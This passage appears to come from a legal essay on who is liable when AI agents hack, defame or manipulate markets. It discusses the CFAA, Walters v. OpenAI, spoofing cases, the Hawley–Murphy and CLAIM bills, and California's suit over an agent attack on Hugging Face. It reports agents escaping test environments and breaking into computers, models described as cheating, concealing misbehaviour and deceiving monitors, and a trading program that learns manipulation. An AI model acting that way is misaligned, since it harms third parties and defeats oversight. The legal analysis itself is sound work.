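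Knowing that something may happen again is still different from knowing that it will. Suppose that one test in 200 ends with a break-in and that a company runs 1,000 tests a year. Before any particular test, the chance of a break-in is 0.5%, which is a risk. Over the year, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is:

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

Given the yearly figure, the company is practically certain that its agents will break into someone's computers. Large building projects raise the same problem in tort law, because the builder can be almost sure that somebody will die. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises courts to limit the substantial certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small group of people in one area. Otherwise every large manufacturer would count as intending the accidents its products are statistically expected to cause. Hugging Face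 was one of thousands of possible targets, so under this approach the yearly figure would not make the attack on it intentional.

The word "intentionally" is a second problem for Kajunju's argument. If a court follows the 1986 committee report, knowledge is not enough to make access intentional, so even a company that was sure a break-in would happen would not be liable unless it wanted one. Kajunju accepts that applying the Act would be complicated and appeals to its spirit, but criminal courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about a statute's scope in the defendant's favour.

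Repetition matters much more where a crime requires only awareness of danger. Just Security describes the Californian case *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before, and she knew she was not strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life, so prosecutors did not have to show that she wanted an attack. An AI company with a similar history could be in serious legal trouble if its agents killed somebody, but the same history might not make it guilty of hacking.

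### Weil's gap

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an AI agent might do what the law punishes people for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The gap is widest for crimes of intent. It can exist even if a jury would find that the agent had an aim and knew the relevant facts, because the court cannot hold the agent liable and no one it can hold liable had that aim. Defenders of the first position on machine intentions, who think the agent has no will and so had no intention, would reach the same result.

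In civil law, Weil's warning could hold for some victims, but not for all. If people were careless in releasing an agent, its victims may have a negligence claim. But many losses from hacking are purely financial, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for such losses. The claim also fails if nobody was careless.

The gap can also reward companies for knowing less about their agents. Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. A company that studies its agents closely collects evidence of what it knew, while one that studies them less can more plausibly say it was surprised. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their assessment of the risks before relaxing any safeguards, because the record can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. But it would also prove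 that the company had noticed the risk, so it helps only if the precautions were sensible.

The issue now matters to the Trump administration's policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument is sound only to the extent that existing law makes someone liable.

### A false statement that nobody at OpenAI made

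A missing state of mind has also been a problem in libel cases, but libel law has more than one level of fault. A private person can often win by proving negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he gave it, but later produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it, and Walters sued OpenAI.

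In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial, on several independent grounds. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the user's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary of a legal complaint as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings and the user had the complaint itself. She also found no evidence of negligence. Walters had argued in effect that a prudent company would not release a system that invents claims about people. The judge replied that this would put OpenAI at fault merely for operating ChatGPT, however careful it was, and that negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher would have done.

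Walters counted as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but no one there knew of this mistake or had any reason to doubt this sentence. Kajunju's argument about hacking faces the same objection, since knowing that a system misbehaves in general does not amount to knowing of the particular wrong. The judge also found that Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

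A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would not require proof of the company's actual malice and would look only at its care in designing and testing the model. Walters would still have lost on this evidence, because he also failed to prove negligence. Under the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, a court could treat the model as knowing whatever it had received during the task. Riehl had pasted in passages of the real complaint, which arguably gave reason to doubt the model's summary. This approach might supply the missing human state of mind, but the statement still would not have been a damaging libel, because its only reader did not believe it.

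### Orders that a program never meant to fill

Financial regulators have more experience than most in looking for intentions in software. A trader "spoofs" a market by placing orders that he intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. For example, large orders to sell suggest that the price is about to fall, and the trader buys cheaply from people who sell in response. Congress banned the practice in 2010 and defined it by the intention to cancel.

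Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the ban. In 2011 he used two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. He earned about $1.4 million in less than three months. At his trial in 2015, his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act like a decoy. The programs cancelled the large orders when they risked being filled.

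Coscia argued on appeal that honest traders also use orders that cancel themselves. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the court answered that those traders are willing to trade under certain conditions, while Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. The court treated the programs' behaviour as evidence of Coscia's intent, much as Mukherjee and Chang would.

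The intention may belong to someone other than the programmer. Writing a program that a customer can use for spoofing does not prove that the programmer wanted him to use it that way. Jitesh Thakkar's company built software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. Prosecutors charged Thakkar too, but in 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury could not agree on the other counts, which prosecutors then dropped.

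In these cases a person had chosen the strategy. *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, a 2020 paper by Takanobu Mizuta, tested whether a program could find such a strategy by itself. A trading program improved its strategy by trial and error in a simulated market where its trades moved prices. Nothing in its instructions concerned manipulation, but manipulation emerged as the most profitable strategy.

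If a trading program learned to spoof, an investigator could rerun it in a simulation and guarantee that its large orders would be filled. A spoofing program would stop placing those orders, because it places them only for their effect on the price, while a legitimate program would usually continue. On the functional view, that would be good evidence of an intention to cancel. But the ban applies to persons, so the investigator would still need a trader who knew what the program was doing and kept it running. A separate rule on manipulation in these markets also covers reckless conduct, so a firm that ignored repeated alerts about its program might break that rule without intending to cancel any orders.

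### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Legislators and prosecutors have proposed several ways to handle cases where no human had the intent a law requires. The proposals differ most over accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Suppose a laboratory tests its agents on well-isolated computers, monitors them constantly and pays outside experts to look for weaknesses. An agent then escapes through an unknown software flaw and does $3 million of damage to another company before the staff can stop it.

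Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act at the beginning of October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as creating both criminal and civil liability for hacking. It would amend the CFAA, and 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out separate requirements for two groups:

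- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

The developers' rule reflects the fourth position, because it concerns only what people knew and did. The operators' rule, if that account follows the bill's wording, also requires a court to decide what it means for an agent to be reckless. Recklessness ordinarily involves noticing a risk, so the court would have to find something like noticing in the agent, as under the second position, or ascribe it to the agent, as under the third. Legislators could avoid the question by making operators liable for consciously ignoring a risk that their agent would hack someone.

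A company that tests its agents' hacking skills knows the agents may be able to hack, so a case against a developer would mostly be about its safeguards. The careful laboratory would not be liable as developer, and probably not as operator. This protects people from conviction for an accident they took every reasonable step to prevent, but the company whose computers the agent damaged would bear the $3 million loss.

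When developers were careless, the bill would close much of Weil's gap, but it would also make a lapse in judgement a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and the Model Penal Code would require at least recklessness unless a legislature clearly chose a lower standard. Congress could keep negligence for civil liability and require conscious disregard of a risk for criminal liability.

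Bailey doubts that even changing the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. The bill could make it a crime for a company to carelessly let an AI agent escape, even though carelessly letting an ordinary computer virus escape might not be one. Supporters can reply that an ordinary virus does not look for a new way in when the first one fails.

### Representative Trahan's draft

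A few days later, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

This too belongs to the fourth position, but it replaces negligence with strict liability. Nobody would need to show that the agent had an intention or that its makers were careless, so the careful laboratory would pay the $3 million. The obvious gain is compensation, but the draft could also change how many tests a laboratory runs, which a negligence rule rarely does.

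The earlier figure was one break-in per 200 tests. If that rate holds even after every reasonable precaution, and each break-in costs other people $3 million, the expected harm is $15,000 per test. A laboratory that gains $10,000 from each test would keep running them under a negligence rule, because it would owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of $5,000 per test, and would stop or find a safer method.

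Companies run some tests to find out whether a model is dangerous before selling it. These tests can benefit others, so a laboratory that pays for every accident under strict liability but receives none of the wider benefit may test too little. It might then release a model with undiscovered dangers, although it would also have to pay for the harm that the model did later. Strict liability also assigns no blame. A careful laboratory and a reckless one would owe the same compensation for the same damage, so legislators who want to punish the reckless one need a separate rule.

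The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a narrower version of the idea in July as a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and it would bar them from arguing that a model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intentions. Barring those arguments matters because courts sometimes excuse a defendant when somebody else's deliberate crime intervened. If the law treated agents as having intentions, a developer might claim that its agent was the intervening criminal. California's AB 316 already blocks arguments based on an AI system's autonomy, but it does not supply the intent that a hacking charge requires.

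The findings in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) compare advanced AI to abnormally dangerous activities, in which reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The classic example is blasting with dynamite. But the careful laboratory's $3 million accident would hardly count as a catastrophe, so this bill would leave the victim in the same position as the Hawley and Murphy bill would.

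Neither federal proposal had become law by early December 2026. If they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Roll Call, Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

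The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and rejects talk of "rogue" AI. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The phrase "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" attributes the agents' conduct to the company, much as the Munich court attributed the AI summaries to Google.

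This approach also belongs to the fourth position, but the complaint describes the models' behaviour in human terms. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a passage in which the models cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. On the state's theory, these tendencies make OpenAI more blameworthy because it knew about them and ran the tests anyway.

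OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a weak argument that the problem was unforeseeable, because if every laboratory had identified it, OpenAI could expect it. Common practice isn't a complete defence to negligence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

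Bonta chose laws that avoid the CFAA's intent requirement. California courts do not ordinarily require proof of intent under the Unfair Competition Law, and a business can violate that law by making statements likely to mislead the public. The state's strongest argument under that law concerns OpenAI's assurances about its testing, because people at the company wrote them. The nuisance claim is less certain, because showing that the harm was foreseeable may not be enough. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, but it required proof that they actually knew of the hazard.

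Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders ending the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If a court counted one for each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, two defendants would owe $3.5 million between them, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models could cost the company far more.

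The careful laboratory would have a good defence to much of a suit like this one, because it told the truth about its precautions and had no earlier escapes to ignore. A judge might still order it to repair the newly discovered flaw, since such an order is meant to prevent future harm and does not depend on past fault. The order would give the company that lost $3 million some protection against a second attack, but the company would have to bring its own claim to recover the money.
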